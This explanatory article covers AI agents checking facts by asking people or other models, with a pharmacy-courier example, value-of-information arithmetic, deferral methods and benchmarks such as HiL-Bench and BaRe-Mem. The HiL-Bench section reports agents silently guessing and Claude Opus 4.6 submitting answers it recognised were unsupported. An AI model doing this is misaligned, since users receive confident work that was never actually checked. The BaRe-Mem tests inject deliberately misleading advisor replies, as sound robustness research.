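# AI agents that check information by asking people and other AI systems

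## What it means for an AI agent to ask someone

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that let it search the web, run code, send messages or spend money. Partway through a task, an agent often lacks a fact it needs, such as whether an item is still on the shelf or whether a colleague already fixed a bug. If no page or file contains that fact, the agent can ask a person or another AI system and use the reply to decide what is true and what to do next. Such a question is a *verification query*, and whoever receives it is the *respondent*.

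Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, including sending messages to other agents. This is close to the definition above and rightly emphasizes tools.

### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." The developer gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it takes. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues writing with the result in view. The software repeats this loop until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other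 reason. The model's *context* is the text it has in view at any moment (its instructions, its earlier steps and the results so far).

The model's context contains a tool's description and the result it returns, but not the code that runs in between. A tool named "call the pharmacy" might phone a pharmacist, play the question to a voice bot or return a canned sentence, and the context could look the same in all three cases.

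### One query from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to have a courier collect a prescribed antibiotic and bring it home by evening. The pharmacy's web page lists the medicine as in stock, but the page was last updated two days ago. The courier charges the full fee even when there is nothing to collect. Before booking, a careful agent writes in its working notes that the listing may be out of date and that the user would lose the fee and a day of treatment if the trip were wasted.

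The agent now has to write a question. If it only asks "Do you have it in stock?", the pharmacy could truthfully say yes and the courier could still make a wasted trip. Rob Frankil, a pharmacist who heads an association of community pharmacies in Philadelphia, explains why in WHYY's *‘I was white-knuckling it’*, a report on the shortage of ADHD medicines. He says a pharmacy may have more of a drug on hand but have already reserved it for existing patients. So the agent names the strength and quantity, and asks whether the pharmacy would release the medicine to a courier for this patient today.

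The agent sends the question through a phone tool and stops running while it waits. The pharmacist looks at the shelf and replies that there is one box left and the shop closes at six. Software turns the speech into text and adds it to the agent's context. The agent then books the courier for five. If the pharmacist had said no, the agent would have tried another shop. If nobody had answered, it would have had to risk relying on the web page, ask someone else, or tell the user that it could not find out.

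By this point the pharmacist's sentence and the web page are both text in the agent's context, and nothing in the loop makes one better evidence than the other. Any extra trust the agent places in the pharmacist has to come from the model's training, its instructions or its reasoning about who was able to check.

### Asking a fact, a wish or a permission

Agents do several other things that resemble a verification query from the outside.

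| What the agent does | In the pharmacy case | What the result settles |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a stored document | Opens the pharmacy's web page | What someone wrote down earlier |
| Sends a verification query | Asks the pharmacist whether a box is available | What is true now, as far as the respondent knows |
| Asks for clarification | Asks the user whether tomorrow would be soon enough | What the user wants |
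| Sends an approval request | Asks the user for permission to pay the courier | What the agent may do |
| Delegates the task | Hands the whole errand to a delivery firm's agent | Who does the work |

Confusing permission with information causes trouble. A user who clicks "yes" when the agent wants to pay for a courier has given permission, but hasn't told the agent whether the medicine is in stock. If the agent treats that click as confirmation that it is, the agent appears careful but has checked nothing. Anthropic's agent software does little to prevent this mix-up. Its developer guide distinguishes approval requests from clarifying questions, but both pause the run through the same code, and the developer's program has to check the tool's name to tell which one has arrived.

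The difference between reading and asking is easier to define. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the skill of recognising mid-task that a gap "cannot be resolved through exploration or inference alone" and taking it to someone who has more information. Exploration covers everything an agent can look up for itself. The benchmark gives agents a tool for asking a simulated human and hides three to five gaps in each task: missing values (42%), ambiguous requests (36%) and contradictory instructions (22%). Many of these gaps concern what the person who set the task wants, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick", so a score on the benchmark measures clarification at least as much as fact-finding.

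Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, and had Claude classify why the agent had stopped. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Gathering diagnostic information or test results came second at 21%, followed by clarifying vague requests (13%), asking for missing passwords or access (12%) and seeking approval (11%). Only the diagnostic category clearly consists of attempts to find out facts about the world. Verification queries are therefore a minority of what agents ask, at least in programming, and findings about asking in general may not apply to them.

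### Witnesses and reviewers

The agent in the pharmacy example could take its doubt to three different parties.

A respondent with access to evidence that the agent lacks, such as a pharmacist who can check the shelf, is a *witness*. A witness can correct the agent even when the agent has reasoned perfectly from the evidence it had. But having access doesn't guarantee that a witness will take care to use it. During a rush, a pharmacist may answer from memory without looking at the shelf.

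If the agent gives the same web page to a second general-purpose model, that model acts as a *reviewer*, a respondent who judges evidence that the agent already has. It might usefully point out that the page is two days old, or that the listing is for a different strength, but it cannot check the shelf to learn whether someone bought the last box this morning. If it replies "yes, in stock", the agent has a second reading of the same page and no new information about the shelf.

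The pharmacy's own AI agent is harder to classify. It is a witness if it can query the live stock system, and possibly a better one than a hurried human, but it is a reviewer if it answers from the text of the pharmacy's website. The caller may have no way of telling which. Two AI agents can already hold this conversation with no pharmacist present. Lumistry (2026), a company that sells software to pharmacies, announced an AI voice assistant in April to answer patients' calls and reduce the number that staff must handle. Medfinder advertises AI agents that find medicines in stock so that clinic staff don't have to call around.

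### The channels in late 2026

AI assistants were consulting people behind the scenes before the current agents existed. In the 2010s, Facebook's assistant M passed work to human staff when the software could not handle it, and Siegler (2026) recalls in *Meta Muse is People* that this was common among assistants of that generation. Models began consulting one another later. By 2023, researchers were having several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Agents can now start such exchanges themselves, in the middle of a job, through a standard tool.

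Claude Code asks its user questions through a tool named AskUserQuestion, and Elfeki and colleagues note that the rival coding agents Codex and Cursor have interactive modes for the same purpose. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how the tool was developed. The team first attached questions to the agent's plan, which confused the model because the answers might contradict the plan. They then asked for questions in a fixed text format, but the model kept adding sentences or dropping options. A dedicated tool worked. It shows the user a box with the questions and blocks the agent's loop until the user answers. Each call carries one to four questions with two to four options each, and the developer can add a free-text field. That field matters more for facts than for preferences, because a multiple-choice question that omits the true answer makes a false answer more likely.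 Helper agents started by the main agent cannot use the tool. Agent Client Protocol (2026) announced in July that a similar feature, which lets agents ask users structured questions, had become a stable part of the protocol, a standard that connects coding agents to code editors.

An outside tool can request information from the user through the AI application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, supports this through a feature specified in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026). For example, a courier's booking service might receive an agent's request, find that it needs a delivery address, and return a request for the address instead of a booking. The application shows the user a short form, then sends the original request again with the answer attached. The standard treats accepting, declining and cancelling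 (closing the form without choosing) as separate outcomes. Separating the last two is sensible because a user who closes the form hasn't necessarily refused. A service must not use the form to request passwords or payment details, and must send the user to a separate web page for those. Because the service writes the question, the agent need not be uncertain about anything for the user to be asked.

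Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced an advisor tool in April that lets a cheaper model consult a more capable one while keeping control of the task. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the working model sends an empty request rather than a question, which is an odd way to ask. The server then gives the advisor the full transcript, including earlier tool results and whatever the working model has written so far, and returns its advice. The advisor has no tools, so it can review the work but cannot phone anyone or reload a web page to check a fact. In Claude Code, where the feature is still experimental, Anthropic says the agent typically consults the advisor before committing to an approach, when an error keeps coming back, and before declaring the task complete. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) have a separate controller decide when to consult,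 on the grounds that language models are poor at detecting where their own reasoning fails.

An agent can question another organisation's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in April 2025 and whose version 1.0 became final in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) explains the sequence in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. An agent's operator posts a file at a fixed web address that states what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the file and sends a message. The reply can be a single message, which suits a query such as "is the box there?", or it can open a task that runs until it succeeds, fails, or is cancelled or rejected, which is delegation. A task can also pause while the other agent asks for more input. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller cannot see its model, memory or tools. That is reasonable for delegation, but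 a caller trying to verify something most needs to know whether the pharmacy's agent consulted the stock system or the website, and the protocol hides this.

The pharmacy example is close to a service that Google already offers. People in the US who search for toys, electronics or health and beauty products nearby can have Google's AI call local shops (Google, 2025). The user answers a few questions about the product, the system makes the calls, and a summary arrives by text or email. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* presents this as a replacement for calling several shops or waiting on hold, and in its help pages for businesses Google tells owners to expect calls about price and availability. The user reads the summary and decides what to do, whereas an agent that books the courier itself acts without a person reading the answer first. Other assistants make more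 general calls. Keverenge (2026), in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, lists Google's Gemini on some Pixel phones, where the user can follow a live transcript and take over the call, along with Grok Bot, Meta's Muse and Claude through outside connectors. Some services also supply human respondents to agents for a fee.

### The argument for asking

Companies present these channels as more than a convenience. Anthropic concludes from its data that "agent-initiated stops are an important kind of oversight in deployed systems". Its main evidence is that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. But how often an agent asks is weak evidence that asking helps, and Anthropic acknowledges in the same study that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Anthropic's conclusion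 follows only if six things are true.

1. *The agent asks at the right moments.* A phone line is no use to an agent that never doubts the two-day-old page, and an agent that rings about everything wastes the pharmacist's afternoon.
2. *The respondent knows, and does not share the agent's error.* A second model that trusts the same stale page will confirm the mistake.
3. *The reply is honest and comes from whom it seems to.* The voice on the line might belong to a seller with a reason to say yes, or the number on the page might not be the pharmacy's.
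4. *The agent gives the reply the right weight.* It should let the pharmacist overrule the web page, and should not let a confident guess overrule something it had right.
5. *Asking does not itself harm anyone.* The call takes up a pharmacist's time and tells a stranger what medicine someone needs.
6. *Someone can check and answer for the exchange.* When the courier finds an empty shelf, there has to be a record of the call and a person or company who bears the cost.

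Premises 1 to 4 concern accuracy. If each held in nine queries out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about two out of three. Actual results could be better, because an agent that rightly discounts a dubious reply loses little except time. But even the best-informed pharmacist cannot help an agent that ignores the answer, so Sowietzki and colleagues treat when to consult and how to use the advice as separate problems. Premises 5 and 6 can fail even when the answer is correct. For example, a call to check a pharmacy's stock may disclose a patient's illness to someone who had no business knowing it.

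## When a question is worth asking

To tell whether an agent asks at the right moments, one needs a standard for what makes a moment right. Decision analysts have had one since about 1960. A question is worth asking if the reply could lead to a better action and the expected improvement is larger than the cost of asking. They call that improvement the *value of information*. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer's work of 1959 for the measure in money, and Raiffa and Schlaifer's of 1961 for the measure in utility, a number for how good an outcome is to the person deciding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to language-model agents. In words, their rule is:

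net value of a question = expected result of the best action after the reply − expected result of the best action now − cost of asking

An agent should ask a question only if the net value of asking is above zero. Even an accurate reply has no value if the agent would have done the same thing without it.

### The pharmacy call in numbers

Suppose the agent has noticed that the pharmacy's listing is two days old and estimates an 80% chance that the antibiotic is in stock. A successful courier trip is worth 20 to the user, a wasted one is worth −30, and sending no one is worth 0. A phone call subtracts 2.

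If the agent acts without calling first, sending the courier has an expected result of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10. This is higher than the 0 from not sending it, so the agent sends the courier.

If the respondent is always right, the agent can send the courier when the box is there and cancel when it isn't. The expected result is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16. This is 6 more than the agent could expect without asking, or 4 more after subtracting the cost of the call.

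Now suppose the pharmacist is right 90% of the time, whether or not the medicine is in stock. The chance that it is in stock and the pharmacist says yes is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The chance that it is out of stock and the pharmacist says yes is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Sending the courier after a yes contributes 0.72 × 20 − 0.02 × 30 = 13.8. Sending the courier after a no would contribute 0.08 × 20 − 0.18 × 30 = −3.8, so the agent cancels and gets 0. The total is 13.8, which is 3.8 more than without asking, or 1.8 more after subtracting the call.

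If the pharmacist is right 75% of the time, a yes contributes 0.60 × 20 − 0.05 × 30 = 10.5. After a no, sending the courier would contribute 0.20 × 20 − 0.15 × 30 = −0.5, so the agent again cancels. The reply adds only 0.5 and the call costs 2, so the agent should send the courier without calling.

With these stakes, the call is worth making if the pharmacist is right at least about 82% of the time. Below about 73%, a "no" is too weak to justify cancelling the trip, so the reply can't change the decision and has no value. But a single accuracy figure can mislead. A phone bot that reads from the listing and always answers "yes" would be right 80% of the time, but its answers would be worthless because it would also say "yes" when the shelf is empty.

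Whether an agent should ask depends on the stakes as well as its doubt. If the penalty for a wasted trip were 3 instead of 30, acting now would be worth 15.4 and a perfect reply would add only 0.6, so the agent shouldn't call even though it would be just as unsure as before. This is why Dong and colleagues object to the common rule of asking whenever a model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. The right threshold depends on the stakes and the burden of asking, so someone has to retune it for each task.

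In their alternative, the model itself calculates whether a question is worth asking. It assigns a probability to each possibility, proposes a few questions with a limited set of answers, and predicts how likely each answer is. It then re-estimates its probabilities as if it had received each answer, and asks the question with the highest net value, if that value is positive. Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In one test that mixed two tasks, naming an animal correctly was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease correctly was worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

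Most of these questions were about what a user wanted, which users usually know, so the tests are weaker evidence about respondents who may be wrong. With this method, the agent also considers only the next question, so it can miss a call that is useful only because it informs the one after, such as asking a pharmacy chain's head office which branch to ring. The calculation depends on the agent's own probabilities. An agent that wrongly gives the stale listing a 99% chance of being right will calculate that even a perfect respondent adds just 0.3, and it won't call. The next section covers whether agents notice such gaps.

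### Learning when someone else is likelier to be right

The pharmacy calculation assumed the respondent's accuracy was known. *Learning to defer* methods estimate it from past cases. They train a model on examples that record both the correct answer and the respondent's answer, and the model learns which cases to hand over to the respondent.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the approach. Researchers had previously trained models to pass on a case when unsure, with a fixed penalty for each pass. A fixed penalty doesn't account for the person who receives the case being better at some cases than others. Madras and colleagues prove that the older method is the special case of theirs in which that person's expected loss is constant.

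In their medical example, a model has learned that it is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, so it passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, passing makes the diagnosis less accurate, and the model should answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor is excellent, the model should pass even cases on which it is fairly confident.

According to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), when all errors count the same, a model should defer on an input exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's own best answer. The paper's training method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each example, it rewards the model for choosing the correct label and, if the expert got that example right, for choosing "defer".

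A system can fail if the model is trained alone, its confidence and the expert's are estimated separately, and the higher one is picked. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the data contain two groups and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier that can only draw a straight line through the data tries to fit both groups and fits neither. If it learned together with the deferral rule, it could leave the larger group to the expert and use its line for the smaller group. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) recounts how later work extended the method to several experts and to a population of them.

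Verification requires less accuracy from the respondent than deferral does, because the agent still makes the decision and can combine the reply with what it already knows. The pharmacist is right 75% of the time and the agent 80%, so under Mozannar and Sontag's rule, the agent would not defer to the pharmacist. But the pharmacist's answer was worth 0.5, before any deduction for making the call, because a wasted trip is worse than a missed one.

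Both approaches imply that an agent's uncertainty is not enough to decide whether it should ask. Uncertainty shows that there is room for improvement, but the respondent may know no more than the agent does. Sowietzki and colleagues add that an unsure agent may recover by itself, while a confident one may badly need advice. Their controller, ARIA, therefore ignores the working model's confidence and considers how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the advisor has already been involved. These signals define 24 possible situations, and ARIA learns from finished tasks in which situations consulting improved the result, after subtracting a small penalty for each consultation.

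The researchers tested ARIA on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with a Gemini Flash model doing the work and a stronger Gemini Pro model advising. The working model solved 18% of the tasks alone. It solved 28% when it consulted at random moments and 48% with ARIA's timing, using a similar number of consultations. It solved 34% when it consulted at every opportunity, but this comparison is a little unfair because each task allowed only four consultations, which the model used at the first four opportunities. When the researchers raised the limit to ten, success rose by 20.7 points and exceeded ARIA's score. This took nearly twice as many consultations as ARIA, so timing matters most when advice is limited.

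ARIA learned to do more than ask for help after errors. On a customer-service benchmark, where explicit error messages were rare, 82% of its consultations came in the later middle of the job. But good timing did not ensure that the working model used the advice well. On the software tasks, 58% of ARIA's remaining failures involved advice that reached the model but had no effect on what it did.

### A memory of who has been right

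ARIA learns when to consult one advisor. An agent that consults several also has to learn whom to believe. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, September 2026) describes a system that does this and can also decide to ignore all of them.

The model that has to answer reads the question with each advisor's reply. Software scores each reply using the numbers that the network computes as it reads. The score combines the advisor's record on similar questions, signs of reliability in the reply, and a constant. The software scores the model's unaided answer in the same way.

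When someone later checks the answers, the software records +1 for each correct one and −1 for each wrong one. It then updates the scoring weights by Bayesian linear regression, a method that tracks both a best estimate and how uncertain that estimate is. It turns each score into a probability of being right:

p = Φ(μ / √(1 + v))

Here μ is the predicted score, v is the uncertainty about it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. With no evidence, μ is 0 and p is one half. The simplest version has one advisor, one kind of question and a prior that counts as much as one observation. In that version, a first correct answer raises p to 0.66, a second raises it to 0.72, and a wrong answer then lowers it to 0.59. Each new outcome moves μ by a smaller fraction of the error, because μ is already based on more evidence.

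BaRe-Mem first uses these probabilities to reduce the model's attention to text from less reliable advisors. Because this only compares advisors with one another, the least bad one keeps its full influence even when all of them are bad. The system therefore also needs a rule for when to act without advice.

That rule uses four quantities. T is the highest reliability among the advisors on this question, and κ is the model's estimated accuracy without advice. The model's accuracy with good advice is ρ, and δ is how much accuracy it loses with bad advice. BaRe-Mem learns ρ and δ from earlier checked answers. The expected accuracy with consultation is:

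A(T) = Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

The model consults if A(T) is at least κ. Rearranging gives T(ρ − κ) ≥ (1 − T)δ, meaning that the expected gain from good advice must cover the expected loss from bad advice. As long as δ is positive and ρ is larger than κ, the model should consult only when

T ≥ δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with good advice (ρ = 0.9), and bad advice lowers its accuracy by 15 percentage points (δ = 0.15). If the model is right 70% of the time alone, it should consult once trust, the probability that the advice is good, reaches 0.15 / 0.35 = 0.43. If it is right 85% of the time alone, trust must reach 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. If a model is more accurate alone than with good advice, and bad advice makes it less accurate, it should never consult.

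BaRe-Mem uses a value-of-information rule that treats all errors as equally bad and ignores the burden of asking. Ignoring that burden limits where the rule is useful, because its score depends partly on the content of each reply and the advisors must answer before it can run. BaRe-Mem therefore decides only whether to use the replies, and a pharmacist serving as an advisor would still have to take the call.

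Feng and colleagues tested the system with six small advisor models. They replaced a growing share of the advisors' answers with fluent, on-topic answers that were wrong. These are the results for the open model Qwen3-14B on the harder tasks, which cover general knowledge, science, reasoning and language understanding:

| Share of misleading replies | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
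| Accuracy with no consultation | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy with plain consultation | 69.8% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy with BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Questions on which BaRe-Mem consults | 90% | 83% | 76% | 61% | 21% |

Plain consultation raised the score by 3.3 points when nobody had tampered with the advice, but slightly lowered it when a quarter of the replies were misleading. BaRe-Mem did better than no consultation at every level of misleading advice tested. A version that weighted the advisors by reliability but had to consult every time scored 75.6% with untampered advice and 54.7% when all the advice was misleading. So weighting the advisors brings most of the benefit when the advice is decent, and being able to ignore them all matters most when it is bad. On easier tasks (school mathematics, programming and questions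 about a given passage), plain consultation never did worse than no consultation for this model, perhaps because the model could check those answers more easily.

The main limit is that BaRe-Mem needs verified outcomes to learn from, though checking fewer than 1% of the questions, or about 170, already produced clear gains. In a benchmark, any chosen answer can be checked, but on a real errand some answers may never be. If the pharmacist says no and the agent cancels the courier, nobody learns whether the box was there. An agent that learned only from completed trips would find out when a yes was wrong, but never when a no was.

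The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which outside developers don't have when they reach the model only through a company's service. It overrates terrible advisors, giving them a reliability of about 0.2 when their true accuracy is close to zero. It also gives old and new outcomes equal weight, so a pharmacy with a hundred good answers last year would keep much of its reputation after a bad month under new staff.

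### Do stronger models gain less?

In BaRe-Mem's formula, a more capable model needs more trustworthy advice before it should consult, provided everything else stays the same. But a stronger model might also make better use of good advice and resist bad advice, which would lower the threshold. With κ = 0.85, ρ = 0.97 and δ = 0.05, for example, the threshold is 0.29, compared with 0.43 for the weaker model. The formula therefore doesn't determine whether stronger models need more trustworthy advice, and the measurements are mixed.

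Feng and colleagues gave six models the same advisors. On the harder tasks with untampered advice, the two models that were weakest on their own gained 5.4 and 6.8 points from plain consultation, while the other four gained between 1.4 and 3.3. This fits the claim that weaker models gain more from advice, although the gains among the other four did not consistently shrink as the models got stronger. Anthropic reports something similar for its advisor tool. With Opus advising, its small model Haiku rose from 19.7% to 41.2% on a web-research benchmark, while the stronger Sonnet gained 2.7 points on a programming benchmark. This comparison is only suggestive because the benchmarks differ.

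The best-known evidence comes from teams of agents. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, holding instructions, tools and computing budgets constant. A single agent's performance was the most robust predictor of whether adding agents would help. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), puts the threshold at about 45% accuracy, above which extra agents tended to make results worse. The effect also depended heavily on the task. Teams improved on the single agent by as much as 80.8% in financial analysis and did up to 70% worse in a planning task set in Minecraft. The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of validation configurations, and Kim and colleagues offer it as a practical rule for choosing a design,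 not as a universal law.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer-service conversations in a preregistered study. Their team consisted of a coordinator, an agent that used the database and a policy advisor, all running on the same model. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. The rule had predicted a benefit in two of these comparisons. The the poor results were partly due to the design, because the coordinator planned without seeing descriptions of the tools. It remained unclear whether the benefit shrank as models got stronger. The estimated slope was −0.41 (95% interval −1.51 to +0.68), which is compatible with a steep decline, no relationship or a rise. Yang and Shi also warn that gains measured from a model's own starting score tend to look smaller for stronger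 models because of how they are calculated. This also applies to the comparison across Feng and colleagues' six models.

A team that splits up a whole job also has coordination costs that a single question to an advisor avoids. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), which studies advice directly, small models needed exact instructions, but a large frontier model working on financial questions still gained, mostly from general directions such as covering every company or person named in the query. The advice helped only where the model's past work showed failures that advice could fix. Such failures seem a better guide to when advice will help than capability alone, because a strong model that keeps making the same mistake can still benefit from a reminder.

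Nearly all of this evidence concerns reviewers. A stronger model needs a reviewer less because it can do more of the reviewing itself. It may also estimate more accurately how often a two-day-old listing is wrong, but it still can't see the shelf as a witness can. If the best estimate is still 80%, a pharmacist who looks at the shelf and always reports it correctly is worth the same 6 points to the strongest model as to the weakest.

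## Whether agents notice that they need to ask

An agent can weigh whether to call the pharmacy only if it suspects that the web page might be wrong. It can fail by guessing silently, treating the two-day-old listing as fact and booking the courier without mentioning any doubt. It can also ask too much, ringing the pharmacist about the address, opening hours and price, all of which are on the web page. Silent guesses are harder to catch because the user can't tell, when the box arrives, whether the agent checked or got lucky, and a benchmark that scores only the finished work doesn't distinguish the two.

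### Scoring the questions

Elfeki and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built HiL-Bench to measure both failures at once. *Precision* is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap in the task. *Recall* is the share of the gaps that the agent resolves by asking. The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

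If an agent sends 50 questions on a task with five gaps and resolves four of the gaps, its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% because only four of its questions were useful. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't get a good score just by asking a lot of questions. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

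Ask-F1 might rate agents that ask few questions more highly than a user would. An agent that asks one good question and guesses at the other four gaps has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, for a score of 33%. That is more than double the score of the agent that asked 50 questions and resolved four gaps. If a needless question takes ten seconds of the user's time and a wrong guess loses a day of treatment, the agent that asked 50 questions should rank higher. Ask-F1 ignores these consequences, so it measures how well an agent spots gaps but not whether each question was worth asking.

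### Using confidence as the trigger

Before today's agents existed, robotics researchers had a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) studied robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. Its system, KnowNo, has a language model list four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and records the model's confidence in each.

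KnowNo then sets a threshold by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a guarantee. The researchers collect 400 example situations in which they know the right step and note how confident the model was in that step. If they want the robot to succeed at least 85% of the time, the simplest version of the method uses the highest threshold that the right step reaches in 341 of the 400 examples, slightly more than 85%. If that threshold is 0.2, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2 in a new situation. It acts if the plastic bowl scores 0.9 and nothing else reaches 0.2, but it asks if the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.3, because two options remain.

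The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are unreliable. A badly overconfident model gives some right answers very low scores, which lowers the threshold. More options then score above it, so the robot asks more questions rather than making more mistakes. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the robot needed 10–24% less human help with this method than with the others they compared.

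But the proof assumes that the human answers accurately and that new situations resemble the examples. A kitchen robot may come close to meeting the second condition, but an agent that books couriers one day and repairs software the next doesn't. Nobody has 400 solved examples of each of that agent's tasks.

Even a well-calibrated agent can fail to notice when it needs to ask. An agent that completes 80 of 100 errands and says it is 80% sure before each one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 20 it should have asked about. Deciding when to ask depends more on *discrimination*, which means having higher confidence on the tasks it will get right than on those it will get wrong. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests agents on more than accuracy, found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent frontier models, while discrimination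 has improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others.

### HiL-Bench

The 300 tasks in HiL-Bench come from two older benchmarks. Half are software tasks in large codebases, and half require the agent to turn a plain English question into a database query. Elfeki and colleagues chose tasks that top models could solve about 90% of the time. Annotators then removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, 1,131 in total. Each piece had to be essential to the task and impossible to look up or guess. For example, annotators could not hide a common default such as three retries, because an experienced programmer would guess it.

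An agent discovers most gaps in its information only once it starts working. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the database, its recall fell from 63% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

The April 2026 results compare how each model performs with full information and how it performs when some information is missing but it has a tool named ask_human. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

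| Tasks and model | Passes with full information | Passes when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 1.5 |
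| GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 4.7 |

The drop is large partly because a single open gap fails the whole task, so an agent can notice well over half of what it doesn't know and still fail most of the time. If Claude had an independent 62% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in about 15% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on 38% of tasks, which is exactly what it scored. The same calculation gives Gemini's 34%. For GPT-5.4-Pro it predicts less than 1%, but the model passed 17% of the database tasks, so its good questions were probably concentrated on a few tasks.

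Every model resolved less than 40% of the gaps in the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common engineering practice that they fill in the usual choice without noticing the gap. Fewer conventions apply to a database of school records, so an undefined word such as "overcrowded" stands out more. By this reasoning, the pharmacy errand is risky because the agent has learned what "in stock" normally means and may assume that meaning without asking.

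### How different models fail

Elfeki and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause, with people checking samples of its work.

The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs. In one case, GPT 5.4 wrote a query that used a database column that, according to its reference material, did not exist. Giving these models the ask_human tool barely changed how they failed, because they rarely suspected that they were missing information.

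Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing problems than at acting on them. It explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as other models, but often never ran the decisive query. Elfeki and colleagues emphasise that in 45% of its "alignment" failures, which include pursuing the wrong goal and making things up, Claude recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. That figure comes from 20 failures in runs without the ask_human tool, where Claude had nobody to ask. Among 20 failures in runs with the tool, the share was still 40%. This fault is different from overconfidence, and better calibration would not fix it.

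On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded most to having someone to ask. Among its tool-related failures, the share in which it never took the critical step fell from 56% to 18%, while the share in which it took the step wrongly rose from 38% to 82%. Elfeki and colleagues interpret this as one kind of failure replacing another, but both kinds became less frequent. Missed steps fell from about 28 to 3 and wrong steps from 19 to 14. The benefit disappeared on software tasks.

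### Training and instructions

If agents stay silent because their training never rewarded questions, rewarding questions should help. Elfeki and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model. During training, the model earned 0.3 points for each question that found a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. The choice of these values determines how readily the agent asks questions. Without the bonus, a question raises the expected score when its chance of finding a gap is above one in four, and the bonus lowers that threshold.

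The model trained on 120 tasks of one type and was then tested on 30 new ones. Its precision, recall and pass rate all rose, so it had not just learned to ask more. A version trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and one trained only on software tasks improved on database tasks, with smaller gains. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting when it lacks information it can't get by itself. Thirty test tasks per type is a small sample for such a broad claim, but the transfer is evidence against the model having memorised what database questions tend to leave out.

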